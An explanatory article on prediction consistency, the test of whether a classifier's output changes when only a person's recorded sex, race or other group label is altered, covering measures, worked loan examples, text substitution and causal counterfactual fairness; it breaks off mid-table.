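# Prediction consistency: testing whether a classifier's prediction changes with a person's group label

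## Individual fairness and the idea of changing only the group label

A classifier has prediction consistency if its output for a person stays the same when someone changes only the recorded sex, race or other sensitive attribute. The term also refers to the test for this property. Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate whether loan applicants will repay. One applicant earns £32,000 a year, has held the same job for six years and missed a card payment last spring. The model gives a 78% chance of repayment when the applicant's sex is recorded as male and 71% when it is recorded as female. Nothing else in the record changed, so unless the model has some random element, the seven-point difference must come from the entry for sex. If the bank lends at 75% and above, it would approve the loan only if the applicant were recorded as male. Equal scores would have shown only that the entry made no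 difference for this one applicant.

The bank's model is a classifier, a function that uses facts about a person to predict which of two classes they belong to, here those who will repay and those who won't. The facts are called features, and one person's features make up a record. Most classifiers first produce a score between 0 and 1, which is the predicted probability that the person belongs to the "positive" class. A threshold then turns the score into a yes or a no. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in the textbook chapter *Classification* that a threshold of one half is best when both kinds of error are equally bad, and a higher one makes sense when a wrong "yes" is worse than a wrong "no". They also warn that lenders often treat default as the positive class, in which case a positive prediction is bad news for the applicant.

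A learning algorithm builds the classifier from training data, which are past records with known outcomes. Evaluators then test it on held-out data, which are records not used in training, because a model can perform better on the cases it was trained on than on new ones. A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, on which a decision should not depend without justification. A person's group label is the value of that attribute in their file, such as "female". An altered record is a copy of the file with a different group label.

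### Fairness to groups and fairness to individuals

Researchers usually sort definitions of fairness into two families, group fairness and individual fairness. Group fairness compares statistics across groups. Its simplest form, statistical parity, requires that the same share of each group get the positive decision. Other forms compare error rates or, as in test fairness and predictive parity, how often the outcome occurs in each group among people with the same score or prediction. Individual fairness requires that similar people get similar treatment. Group measures dominate applied work. In *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the fact that anyone with the predictions, outcomes and group labels can calculate group measures, whereas individual fairness needs somebody to define "similar".

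Group averages can hide unfair treatment of individuals, though. In an example from *Fairness in Machine Learning* (de Raaij, 2026), two groups each have four members, two qualified and two not. The classifier gets everyone right in one group and everyone wrong in the other. Half of each group receives a "yes", so statistical parity holds, even though the classifier accepts both unqualified people in the second group and rejects both qualified ones. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), which put individual fairness into mathematical form, describes a malicious version in which a firm deliberately picks unqualified members of a minority and later uses their poor results to justify rejecting the minority.

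Conversely, a classifier can satisfy individual fairness while groups receive very different outcomes. Dwork and colleagues imagine a lender with two loan offers, one on better terms, and a population that falls into two clusters by creditworthiness. In a population of 1,000 with their proportions, the minority has 100 members, 90 of them in the weaker cluster, and the majority has 900, also with 90 in the weaker cluster. If the lender shows the better offer to everyone in the stronger cluster and nobody else, 10% of the minority and 90% of the majority see it, even though the lender treats people with similar credit alike.

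Closing that gap usually means using the group label. Benítez-Peña and colleagues consider a lender who keeps the model but adjusts its outputs until each group gets the same distribution of predictions. The adjustment has to differ by group, unless everyone gets the same prediction, which would make the model useless. If the lender sets the threshold at 75% for men and 70% for women, an applicant who scores 72% under either label is refused as a man and gets a loan as a woman. The adjustment brings the groups closer together but makes the decision depend on the label, which a test of prediction consistency detects. Whether this dependence is objectionable is a separate question, and people who favour affirmative action will often think it isn't.

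### A distance between people

To make "similar people, similar treatment" precise, Dwork and colleagues measure two distances. One is between people and the other is between the outputs they receive. In the notation of later work the condition is

D(h(x), h(x′)) ≤ L · d(x, x′) for every pair of people x and x′.

Here h(x) is the classifier's output for person x, d is the distance between two people for the task at hand, D is the distance between two outputs, and L is a fixed number that only converts between the two distance scales. Mathematicians call this inequality a Lipschitz condition. The 2011 paper has no L, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. *SenSeI* (Yurochkin and Sun, 2020) is among the papers that include it.

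For a yes-or-no outcome, D can be the difference between two probabilities of a "yes". When L = 1 and two applicants are 0.05 apart, a 0.78 chance of a loan for the first means the second must have a chance between 0.73 and 0.83. At a distance of 1, the condition places no restriction. These are chances of actually getting the loan, because Dwork and colleagues let the classifier draw its decision at random. Randomness helps because a fixed threshold can give nearly identical people opposite decisions. A threshold at 75%, for example, rejects an applicant with a score of 74.9% and accepts one with 75.1%.

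The main difficulty is choosing d, the distance that measures how different two people are. Someone has to decide how many pounds of income offset one missed payment, and whether a career break makes two applicants less alike. Counting the break could reflect a real difference in credit risk, or it could penalise people for having children. Dwork and colleagues said that one of the most challenging aspects of their framework was justifying the assumption that such a distance is available. They expected that in practice it would be society's best current approximation, and they wanted it to be public and open to revision, perhaps proposed by a regulator or a civil rights organisation. If past discrimination has depressed one group's credit scores and the distance relies on those scores, a classifier can satisfy the condition and still perpetuate that discrimination.

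Asking experts for the distance between every pair of people is impractical, since 1,000 applicants make 499,500 pairs. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, still describe the lack of a distance measure as the bottleneck that has kept individual fairness from wide use. They ask experts easier questions instead, such as "is this chest X-ray more like that one or the other one?" They assume that experts sometimes err, but less often as the gap between the two distances grows. An algorithm then searches for the weighting of features that best explains the answers. They prove that the estimate approaches the true distance as the number of individuals grows, provided that a true distance of the assumed form exists. This is useful statistical progress, but the method recovers the experts' own sense of who resembles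 whom, including their prejudices.

Prediction consistency avoids most of this trouble because it needs only one judgement about distance: two records that differ only in the group label are at distance zero. When d(x, x′) = 0, the right-hand side of the condition is zero for any L, so the two outputs must be identical. A strict mathematical metric does not allow a distance of zero between different points, but Dwork and colleagues note that they need only a function that is symmetric, never negative, and zero between a person and themselves. Benítez-Peña and colleagues use the same construction, with a small tolerance in place of exact equality, and call it a special case of the Lipschitz definition. *Re-formalization of Individual Fairness* (Kamishima, 2023) starts from Aristotle's maxim of treating like cases alike and reaches a similar condition, in which the sensitive attribute makes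 no further difference to the prediction once the other features are fixed.

Because of this simplification, the test compares each record only with its own altered copy. A model could therefore give 78% to an applicant on £32,000 and 20% to an otherwise identical applicant on £32,001 and still pass. Kamishima's formula has the same limit, and Kamishima acknowledges that counting people as "like" only when their features match exactly works poorly for continuous quantities.

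The right distance is sometimes greater than zero. Dwork and colleagues describe a minority whose most talented students go into science and engineering, while the majority's go into finance. A recruiter who ignores group membership and looks for finance students in both groups picks the wrong people from the minority. The same entry on a record means different things in the two groups, so a good classifier would use the label. Similarly, *Classification* mentions drugs whose suitability legitimately varies with race where race correlates with an underlying cause. The test therefore depends on first judging that the label should be irrelevant to the task, as most people readily would for the loan applicant.

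### Résumés with the names changed

Social scientists used the idea of changing only the group label long before anyone applied it to software. In a correspondence study, researchers send employers or landlords written applications that are comparable except for a signal of group membership, and count the replies. British researchers were running such studies by 1970, and the survey *Field Experiments on Discrimination* reports that correspondence studies make up by far the largest share of field experiments on discrimination.

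The best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). Between July 2001 and May 2002, they answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. They took distinctively White and distinctively African-American first names from Massachusetts birth certificates, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested and dropped names that did not suggest the expected race. They sent most advertisers four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly chose which one of each pair carried an African-American name. Because they assigned names at random, the résumés with White names and those with African-American names had the same education and experience on average.

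Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with African-American names 6.45%, a ratio of 1.5. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimated that a White name increased callbacks as much as eight extra years of experience would. Stronger résumés raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% under White names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% under African-American names, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

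The study counted only callbacks, not job offers or wages. A name only suggests race, and some employers may have missed the suggestion or inferred social class from the name, although callback rates for individual names showed little relationship with the education of mothers who chose them.

Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, adapt the design to screening models. An auditor changes the names on a set of résumés and feeds both versions to the model. Yurochkin and Sun write the probability that the decision for a résumé changes when the name does as P{h(X) ≠ h(T(X))}, where T swaps the name, and they present the 2004 experiment as a measurement of it. The experiment did not quite measure this probability, because no employer saw the same résumé under two names. It could compare only average callback rates, in which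 opposite changes cancel. If a White name would have gained a callback in 5% of cases and lost one in 1.8%, the rates would differ by the observed 3.2 points while 6.8% of decisions changed. The 3.2 points are therefore an estimate of the minimum share of decisions that change with the name. An auditor testing a classifier can avoid this problem by scoring the same record under both labels and comparing each pair of predictions.

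### Dependence through other features

Changing only the group label tests whether a classifier uses the label itself. It does not detect dependence through a proxy, a feature that carries information about the sensitive attribute, because proxies keep their old values in the altered record. If a bank deletes the field for sex, its model will pass automatically but may still distinguish men from women by occupation or shopping history. *Classification* explains that a visit to one website reveals almost nothing about a person's gender, but a whole browsing history can reveal it, so a classifier trained without the gender field can end up computing essentially the same function as one trained with it. *Towards a Measure of Individual Fairness for Deep Learning* (2020) acknowledges that its measure of sensitivity to the protected attribute has this gap, though in its preliminary experiments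 the models with unequal group outcomes did tend to rely on that attribute directly. The résumé experiment illustrates both kinds of dependence. Bertrand and Mullainathan also assigned postal addresses at random within each city, and addresses in wealthier or Whiter neighbourhoods brought more callbacks. Among real applicants, whose addresses are not random, that preference would widen the racial gap, and swapping names would not detect it. Counterfactual fairness could count this effect because it carries the causal effects of a different group membership through to the other features.

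## What is measured: gaps in probability and changes in decision

An auditor who scores every applicant under both labels ends up with two columns of probabilities. Write p(x, a) for the predicted probability of a person whose group label is a and whose other features are x. That person's probability gap is

|p(x, a) − p(x, a′)|

where a′ is the label in the altered record and the bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. The loan applicant with a 78% chance of repayment as a man and 71% as a woman has a gap of 0.07. A classifier has exact prediction consistency if the gap is zero for everybody. Models that use the label rarely manage that, so the auditor has to boil many gaps down to a few numbers. Suppose a bank that lends at 75% and above has five applicants:

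| Applicant | Probability as a man | Probability as a woman | Man minus woman | Loan as a man? | Loan as a woman? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.780 | 0.710 | +0.070 | yes | no |
| B | 0.720 | 0.790 | −0.070 | no | yes |
| C | 0.400 | 0.200 | +0.200 | no | no |
| D | 0.751 | 0.749 | +0.002 | yes | no |
| E | 0.930 | 0.930 | 0 | yes | yes |

The signed mean is the average of the "man minus woman" column. The auditor has to subtract in the same direction for everyone, whichever sex the original record showed, or the sign is meaningless. In this example the signed mean is +0.04, so the label "male" raises the predicted probability by about four percentage points on average. The signed mean shows whether the model favours one sex overall, and it is the closest counterpart to the difference in callback rates that Bertrand and Mullainathan measured. Opposite changes also cancel in this measure.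 The signed mean for A and B alone is zero, although A would get a loan only as a man and B only as a woman.

The mean absolute gap averages the gaps after dropping their signs. It is 0.07 for A and B, and 0.068 for all five applicants. The signed mean is never larger in size than the mean absolute gap, and the difference between their sizes shows how much the positive and negative gaps cancel.

Either average can hide a rare but large gap. If 999 applicants have no gap and one has a gap of 0.50, the mean absolute gap is only 0.0005. The maximum gap would show that case, but a single odd record can determine the maximum. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025), which compares predictions for similar people, therefore uses one score for the greatest sensitivity and another for the average variation.

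A compromise is to report the share of people whose gap exceeds some tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05, that is three of the five applicants. Whoever sets the tolerance has to justify it. An insurer that raises the premium with every point of predicted probability has reason to set it lower than a bank that only checks whether the prediction passes a threshold. The mean absolute gap limits how large this share can be. By Markov's inequality, if the mean is m, the proportion of people with a gap of at least t cannot exceed m/t. In the table, at most 34% of applicants could have a gap of 0.20 or more, and 20% do. Yurochkin and Sun use the same inequality to turn a guarantee about the average person into one about most people.

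There is a good case for keeping the individual gaps as well as any summary of them. *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* (Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, 2025) uses scores of individual unfairness to compare imperfect classifiers and to see which subgroups are harmed. It also retains the evidence about each person, because an average is of little use to someone contesting a decision.

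### When the decision changes

Decision consistency is the share of people whose yes-or-no prediction is the same under every group label tried. In the table it is 40%, because only C and E get the same answer twice. (Software testers call the other 60% causal discrimination.)

C has by far the largest gap, but both of C's probabilities are well below 75%, so the bank refuses the loan either way. D's gap is only a fifth of a percentage point, yet it reverses the decision because the threshold falls between D's two probabilities. Decision consistency therefore depends on the threshold as well as on the model. If the bank lowered its threshold to 30%, C would be the only applicant whose decision changed with the group label, and decision consistency would rise to 80% without any change in the probabilities.

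The better comparison depends on how the bank uses the score. If the bank only checks whether the score passes the threshold, C loses nothing from the lower probability. If it also uses the score to set interest rates or credit limits, or if a loan officer sees the number, the gap could do harm that decision consistency doesn't measure. Changing D's label changes the loan decision, but so would almost any other small change to D's record. An auditor who reports both measures and the threshold lets readers distinguish a model that relies heavily on the label from one that has many applicants near the threshold.

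### Logistic regression

In logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, it is possible to work out the gap exactly. The model works with odds, the chance of repayment divided by the chance of default, so a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3. It sets the natural logarithm of the odds equal to a weighted sum of the features:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = c + w·x + b·s

Here s is 1 if the label is "male" and 0 if it is "female", b is the coefficient on the label, and c + w·x is the sum of the other terms. Changing the label from "female" to "male" adds b to every applicant's log-odds, which multiplies their odds by e^b.

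A coefficient of b = 0.4 multiplies the odds by 1.49. An applicant with a probability of 0.50 has odds of 1, which become 1.49, and the probability rises to about 0.60. An applicant at 0.90 has odds of 9, which become 13.4, and the probability rises to about 0.93. The same coefficient produces a gap of ten percentage points for the first applicant and three for the second. At 0.99 the gap is a third of a point.

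The largest possible gap follows from the shape of the curve that converts log-odds to probabilities, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The curve is steepest at z = 0, where the probability is one half, and flattens equally on both sides. A step of length b therefore raises the probability most when it is centred on zero, running from −b/2 to b/2. The gap is then σ(b/2) − σ(−b/2), which simplifies to tanh(b/4), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. Allowing for either sign of b, every applicant satisfies

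|p(x, 1) − p(x, 0)| ≤ tanh(|b|/4)

For b = 0.4, the limit is 0.0997, reached by an applicant whose probability changes from about 0.45 to 0.55. An auditor who knows b can therefore calculate the largest possible probability gap without scoring anyone. For small coefficients, this limit is roughly |b|/4, so keeping every gap below one percentage point requires |b| below about 0.04.

The cap gives little information about decisions. At a threshold of 0.75, the label determines the outcome for everyone whose probability as a woman is at least 0.668 but below 0.75. The same model would have a decision consistency of 95% if 5% of applicants fell in that band, and 70% if 30% did.

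Because b is the same for everyone, all the gaps in this model also have the same sign, so the signed mean and the mean absolute gap have the same size. This model could not produce the opposite differences of A and B, which require a model in which the label's effect depends on other features. Examples are a logistic regression with an extra term for sex combined with length of career, or a decision tree or neural network that has learned such a combination.

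### More than two labels

Many sensitive attributes have more than two values. For these, the probability gap naturally extends to the range, which is the highest probability a person gets under any label minus the lowest. Yurochkin and Sun instead report the standard deviation across labels, which gives less weight to a single unusual label. Suppose a comment gets a 0.30 probability of being toxic with each of 49 identity words and 0.50 with a 50th. The range is 0.20, but the standard deviation is only 0.028.

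Adding labels can lower decision consistency but never raise it, because a person counts as inconsistent if even one alternative label changes the decision. Suppose each alternative label changes the decision for 1% of people. With one alternative, decision consistency is 99%. With 49 alternatives, it would be about 61% if the changes were independent, 99% if the same people were affected every time, and 51% if no two labels affected the same person.

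Yurochkin and Sun's experiments with their training method, SenSeI, illustrate how the number of labels tested can affect consistency scores. They took online comments that mentioned an identity, replaced the identity word with each of 49 others ("gay" with "straight" or "muslim", for example), and checked whether the classifier's toxicity verdict stayed the same. An ordinarily trained model was consistent across all 50 versions for 62.1% of comments. In another task, a model predicted which of 28 occupations a person had from a short biography. They made only one altered version of each biography, changing the pronouns, titles and name to another gender, and the ordinarily trained model was consistent for 94.2% of biographies. They remark that consistency is easier to attain with only one type of change. We therefore can't tell from the two percentages which model depends more on group membership.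 A fairer comparison would use the average share of decisions that change between two labels, which doesn't automatically grow with the number of labels.

### As a statement about probability

Kamishima writes the condition in terms of probability:

Pr[Ŷ | S, x] = Pr[Ŷ | x] for every x

Ŷ is the prediction, S is the sensitive attribute, and x is the person's other features. Once x is known, learning S does not change the probability of any prediction. Statisticians call this conditional independence.

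This form also works for classifiers with a random element. If a lender approves an applicant with probability 0.78 under either label, the condition holds. Yet two separate draws for that applicant would differ about 34% of the time (2 × 0.78 × 0.22), so an auditor who compared single decisions would find inconsistency even though the approval probability doesn't depend on the label. Removing x from the condition gives Pr[Ŷ | S] = Pr[Ŷ], which is statistical parity, a group fairness criterion. Kamishima therefore calls the version with x "individual statistical parity" and shows that it matches the condition a model meets when its developers leave out the sensitive attribute.

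The condition is limited to combinations of S and x that occur. If every record with the entry "husband" also has the label "male", the left-hand side is undefined for a female husband, so the condition does not restrict how the model would score one. An auditor who changes the label and runs the model still gets a score, though it may not mean much.

### Prediction sensitivity

Neural networks allow a shortcut that needs no altered record. *Towards a Measure of Individual Fairness for Deep Learning* defines prediction sensitivity as the size of the derivative of the prediction with respect to the sensitive attribute:

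|∂F(x) / ∂a|

F(x) is the model's output and a is the entry for the attribute. The derivative is the rate at which the output would change if a moved slightly. The software that trains neural networks already calculates derivatives, so computing one more for each prediction adds little computation. The Adult dataset is a standard benchmark in which models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In a trial on this dataset, the feature with the highest average sensitivity was "relationship", ahead of sex and race. Its entries include "husband", so it probably acts as a proxy for sex. When the researchers discarded predictions that were highly sensitive to sex, group outcomes became more equal among the remaining predictions.

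The derivative measures the effect of a small change, but a group label jumps from one value to another, so the derivative can be a poor guide to the effect of changing it. In the logistic model, its size is |b|·p(1 − p). With b = 0.4 and p = 0.50, that gives 0.100, close to the true gap of 0.099. But with an extreme coefficient of b = 4, an applicant with a probability of 0.02 has a sensitivity of 0.08, while changing the label raises the probability to 0.53. A decision tree's output changes only in steps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, even if the tree splits on sex. The paper acknowledges that its measure describes only one point and that the measure's scale varies between models. A sensitivity of 0.1 could be negligible in one network and large in another. Where an auditor can change the label and score the record again, the probability gap is the better measure.

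The shortcut becomes more useful when there is no label to change. Maughan, Ngong and Near (2022), in *Prediction Sensitivity*, train a second model, A, to predict group membership from the features. They then calculate

PS(x) = |∇A(x)| · |∇F(x)|

Each ∇ is a list of derivatives, one per feature. The formula multiplies each feature's influence on predicted group membership by its influence on the classifier's output, and adds the products. Suppose occupation has an influence of 0.6 on A and 0.2 on F, and income has 0.1 and 0.5. The total is 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17, mostly from occupation, the stronger proxy. Training A requires group labels, but applying the measure to a new person requires neither their label nor their outcome, so a bank could monitor every prediction after deployment. Outsiders could not do this, because the calculation requires access to both models' internals.

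Maughan and colleagues intend this to approximate counterfactual fairness. They concede that it can raise false alarms, since A may pick up correlations unrelated to the effects of group membership. Because the formula uses absolute values, it also can't account for two influences that offset each other.

Krishna, Dhamala and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*, generalise the idea to any number of classes and features. Their accumulated prediction sensitivity is

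P = wᵀJv

J is a table whose entry in row k and column i is |∂f_k/∂x_i|, the sensitivity of the probability of class k to feature i. The weights w set how much each class counts, the weights v set how much each feature counts, and each set adds up to one. In a model with a single output, putting all of v on the sensitive attribute gives the original measure. Krishna and colleagues prove that, given suitable distance measures, P cannot exceed L if the classifier satisfies the Lipschitz condition with constant L. They also prove that, with v on the protected features alone, P is zero if the classifier satisfies what they call statistical parity. Their working definition of parity is that the output stays the same when only the protected features change. This definition describes prediction consistency, which a model can have while approving far more men than women.

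They then asked people whether particular outputs seemed biased, for example when a model labelled "she worked in a hospital" as a nurse rather than a doctor. With v taken from a list of gendered words, the correlation between P and these judgements was 0.34 for biographies and 0.23 for online comments, barely above the 0.33 and 0.21 of an existing counterfactual measure. Taking v from a model that predicts gender, and so also picks up words like "volleyball", raised the correlations to 0.40 and 0.36. Multiplying in the words' numerical representations raised them to 0.44 and 0.37. The improvement suggests that proxies for gender affect whether people see an output as biased. But even the best correlation is modest, and an output can look stereotyped even when changing the person's gender would not change it.

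### Other measures called consistency

The name "consistency" more often refers to a comparison between different people. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, introduced a score that compares each person's prediction with those of their k nearest neighbours, the k people in the data whose features are most similar. IBM's open-source toolkit AI Fairness 360, or AIF360, calculates it as

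1 − (1/n) Σᵢ | ŷᵢ − (1/k) Σⱼ ŷⱼ |

with five neighbours by default. The outer sum runs over all n people and the inner one over the neighbours of person i. (The 2013 paper prints the formula without averaging the neighbours' predictions first, which would give a low score even to a model that treated everyone the same.) If an applicant gets a loan and only two of the five neighbours do, that applicant contributes |1 − 0.4| = 0.6 to the average that the formula subtracts from one. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (2026) lists such nearest-neighbour measures among the most widely used fairness audits.

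This calculation compares people's decisions with their neighbours' without changing any group label, so its result can be the opposite of the label test's. Suppose a bank refuses all women and approves all men, and women's records mainly resemble other women's. Everyone gets the same decision as their neighbours, so the score is a perfect 1, even though changing the label would reverse every decision. Conversely, the model that passed the label test despite treating £32,000 and £32,001 very differently would score lower here. *EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) lists "consistency" separately from "counterfactual fairness" when explaining fairness measures to lay people.

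Nearest-neighbour consistency also brings back the problem of choosing a distance between people. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) uses it for its simplicity but warns that it is sensitive to the choice of distance and that averaging can hide what happens to individuals. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, address the second problem by scoring each person separately. The score is the difference between a person's prediction and a weighted average of their neighbours' predictions, with closer neighbours counting more. They point out that differences can still cancel. For example, an applicant with a prediction of 0.50 and two equally close neighbours at 0.20 and 0.80 gets a score of zero. A person with no neighbours also gets zero, and a person's score can change when other people join or leave the data.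 The probability gap has none of these problems because it depends only on the model and the one record.

"Prediction consistency" can also mean agreement among retrained models. Training a model several times with different random starting points can produce versions that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2024) studies this in language models adapted to read rows of a table. It defines prediction range as the highest probability any version gives a person minus the lowest, and arbitrariness as the share of people on whom at least two versions conflict. These formulas look much like the ones for labels, but they compare different models on the same record. Ten versions that all take seven points off for women would agree perfectly and still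 fail the label test. Versions that ignore sex could pass it but disagree about who gets a loan.

Some lessons from measuring agreement between models also apply here. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, object that many such measures use only the final yes or no and ignore the probabilities. They add that models can agree and all be wrong. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which measures agreement patient by patient, also separates whether a prediction is correct from whether an equally valid model could have given a different one.

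## How the altered record is made

An auditor can change one entry in a record or rewrite most of it, and the same classifier can pass one version of the test and fail another. Take the loan applicant on £32,000 with a missed card payment and a 78% chance of repayment. His full record lists him as white and, under family relationship, as "husband". Suppose he also attached a short letter saying, "I am a father of two, and I missed the payment while I was on paternity leave."

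### Swapping one column

The simplest method is to copy the record, change "male" to "female" and score the copy with the same model. The income, job, missed payment, "husband" entry and letter stay the same. In the bank's model, the score falls from 78% to 71%.

Software often stores sex in two columns, one for "male" and one for "female", and may have calculated further columns from them, such as sex multiplied by years in work. To swap a person's sex, the auditor has to change all of these columns together, or the model could receive a record of somebody who is both male and female.

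A column swap detects direct use of the label, even a complicated use such as a penalty that applies only to women with short careers, as long as some of the audited records are of people with short careers. It misses any dependence on group membership that comes through the entries the swap leaves unchanged.

### Swapping several attributes together

Suppose another lender's model gives 78% to white men, white women and Black men with this applicant's finances, but 70% to Black women. Changing only his sex or only his ethnicity leaves the score at 78%, while changing both lowers it to 70%. An auditor who changes one column at a time would therefore miss the penalty in this applicant's file. The auditor could still find it in the files of white women and Black men, because changing one column in those files produces a Black woman's record.

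The number of altered versions grows quickly as attributes are added. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and three age bands make 30 combinations, so each record has 29 altered versions. Only seven of these change a single attribute, but they are still worth running because the effects of joint changes can offset each other. If "female" took five points off a score and "Black" added five, changing both would show no gap.

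Sometimes two attributes need to change together because one is the source of the other. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) argues that if a person's race is protected, their mother's race should be too. *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models* (Chockler and Halpern, 2022) makes the same argument about a person's religion and their parents' religion. If only the applicant's religion were swapped, a bank that held both entries could pass the test while relying on the parents' religion. Ordinary features such as income and occupation still stay fixed, so a joint swap, like a single one, doesn't detect their use as proxies.

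### Changing linked entries

A column swap changes this applicant's sex to female but leaves the family relationship as "husband". A linked swap also changes "husband" to "wife". Suppose the bank's model is a logistic regression in which changing "male" to "female" lowers the log-odds of repayment by 0.37, and changing "husband" to "wife" lowers them by another 0.50. The column swap lowers the score from 78% to 71%, while the linked swap lowers it to 60%, so the gap is 18 points instead of seven. A linked swap can also reveal a gap when a bank has deleted the column for sex but kept the one for family relationship.

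The auditor has to decide which entries count as linked. A defensible rule is to change only those that differ by sex by definition, such as "husband", "Mr" or "father". Occupation and income only correlate with sex, and no entry is the female equivalent of "bus driver" or "£32,000". A linked swap therefore leaves them unchanged and misses discrimination that works through them.

Even entries that differ by definition can require the auditor to choose what to change. If the file also records the sex of the applicant's spouse, changing only the applicant's sex turns a man married to a woman into a woman married to a woman, while changing both produces a woman married to a man. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) discusses a legal dispute with the same structure, in which an employer fires a man for being married to a man. He suffered discrimination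 because of his sex if he is compared with a woman married to a man, who would have kept the job, but because of his sexual orientation if he is compared with a woman married to a woman, whom the employer would also have fired. The US Supreme Court, in a 2020 ruling quoted in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025), described the legal test as changing one thing at a time, but the difficulty is deciding what counts as one thing. An auditor of the loan model can at least score both versions and report which comparison produced the gap.

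Some proxies have no agreed translation. Chockler and Halpern imagine a bank whose system works out from social media which religious holidays an applicant celebrates. Changing the entry for religion does not change the old posts, so the altered record still reveals the original religion. For such inputs, they propose a separate check in which a regulator first decides which "allowed variables", such as salary, the bank may use despite their correlation with a sensitive attribute. The regulator then examines whether the remaining inputs reveal the sensitive attribute, either alone or in combination with the allowed ones. For example, if men and women own pets equally often, but ownership is correlated with salary only among men, then pet ownership reveals nothing about sex by itself but does reveal something when salary is also known. This check finds proxies that a swap would miss, but it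 examines the data rather than the predictions, so it can flag an input that barely affects anyone's score.

### Replacing words in text

To test a model that reads the applicant's letter, the auditor changes "father" to "mother" and "paternity leave" to "maternity leave" and keeps every other word. This test works even if the model has no column for sex. If the score changes, the model responds to those words.

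Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, gave this method a formal definition. They studied classifiers that flag toxic comments, one of which put the probability that "Some people are gay" is toxic at 98%, against 2% for "Some people are straight". Starting from a list of identity words, they take each pair of words and replace every occurrence of one with the other. A classifier f has what they call counterfactual token fairness if

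|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

for every comment x and every altered comment x′ made from it, where ε is a tolerance that the auditor sets. (A token is a word or part of a word that the model handles as one unit.) In these comments the identity word describes whoever the comment mentions. A classifier could pass and still be harsher on comments by gay authors, if it picked up on some other feature of their writing.

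The method changes only the words on the list, and swapping them one pair at a time can produce odd sentences. Garg and colleagues note that turning "Christians go to church" into "Jews go to temple" takes two changes. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) extends the method to texts with several identity words, because earlier work had mostly tested short texts or texts with only one such word. Words with more than one meaning can also be swapped wrongly, as when a program that ignores context turns "black coffee" into "Asian coffee". The word "her" has to become "his" in some sentences and "him" in others. Substitution also does not change dialect, hobbies or choice of topic, and a model may have learned to associate any of these with a group.

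Some comments should not get the same score as their altered versions. "That's so gay" is a common insult, but "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and warn that requiring equal scores for them can harm the more vulnerable group. To avoid these pairs, they focused on short comments that human raters had judged non-toxic, reasoning that the toxicity of such comments is less likely to depend on an identity word. They acknowledge that this avoids many but not all asymmetric pairs, since a harmless comment about "black power" may well become toxic when the phrase is changed to "white power". One of their models, trained to give altered comments the same score as the originals, missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary model had caught, and 27 of those had an asymmetric counterpart.

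In Britain, statutory paternity leave lasts up to two weeks and maternity leave can last a year. Changing "paternity" to "maternity" in the applicant's letter therefore leaves it grammatical but also implies a longer period on reduced pay. A lower score could reflect prejudice against mothers or a reasonable inference about money. The auditor could avoid this ambiguity by writing "two weeks' leave" in both versions.

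Tests of hiring most often change the person's name, but a name can suggest more than race. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) cites studies in which names associated with Black people affected beliefs about social class and criminal records. If results differ after a name swap, the name had an effect, but the test doesn't show which of its associations was responsible.

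### Carrying the change through a causal model

All the methods so far leave the income at £32,000. But if employers pay women less for the same work, the applicant would probably have earned less as a woman. Kusner and colleagues define counterfactual fairness to take account of such effects. Their test needs a causal model, which has three ingredients: background variables U, which nobody observes and nothing else in the model causes; observed variables, such as sex and income; and an equation that determines each observed variable from its causes. Write A for the sensitive attribute, X for the other features and Ŷ for the prediction. A classifier is counterfactually fair if

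P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every record (x, a), every possible prediction y and every other value a′ of the attribute. The expression Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) means the prediction that the person would get if A were set to a′ and the consequences followed, with the background variables unchanged. Both sides are conditional on the person's actual record, because that record is the evidence about their background.

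To see how this works, suppose that income in thousands of pounds follows the equation

X = 20 + 4A + 2U

where A is 1 for men and 0 for women, and U is a measure of skill that the bank never sees. At any level of skill, men earn £4,000 more. The calculation has three steps:

1. Infer the background variables. The applicant is a man on £32,000, so 32 = 20 + 4 + 2U, and U is 4.
2. Change the attribute. Set A to 0 and keep U at 4.
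3. Recompute the features. Income becomes 20 + 0 + 8 = 28, or £28,000.

One simple classifier uses only income, X, and gives a repayment probability of 0.14 + 0.02X. A second also uses sex and adds 0.08 for women.

| Version of the applicant | Sex | Income | Income-only classifier | Classifier with income and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original record | male | £32,000 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
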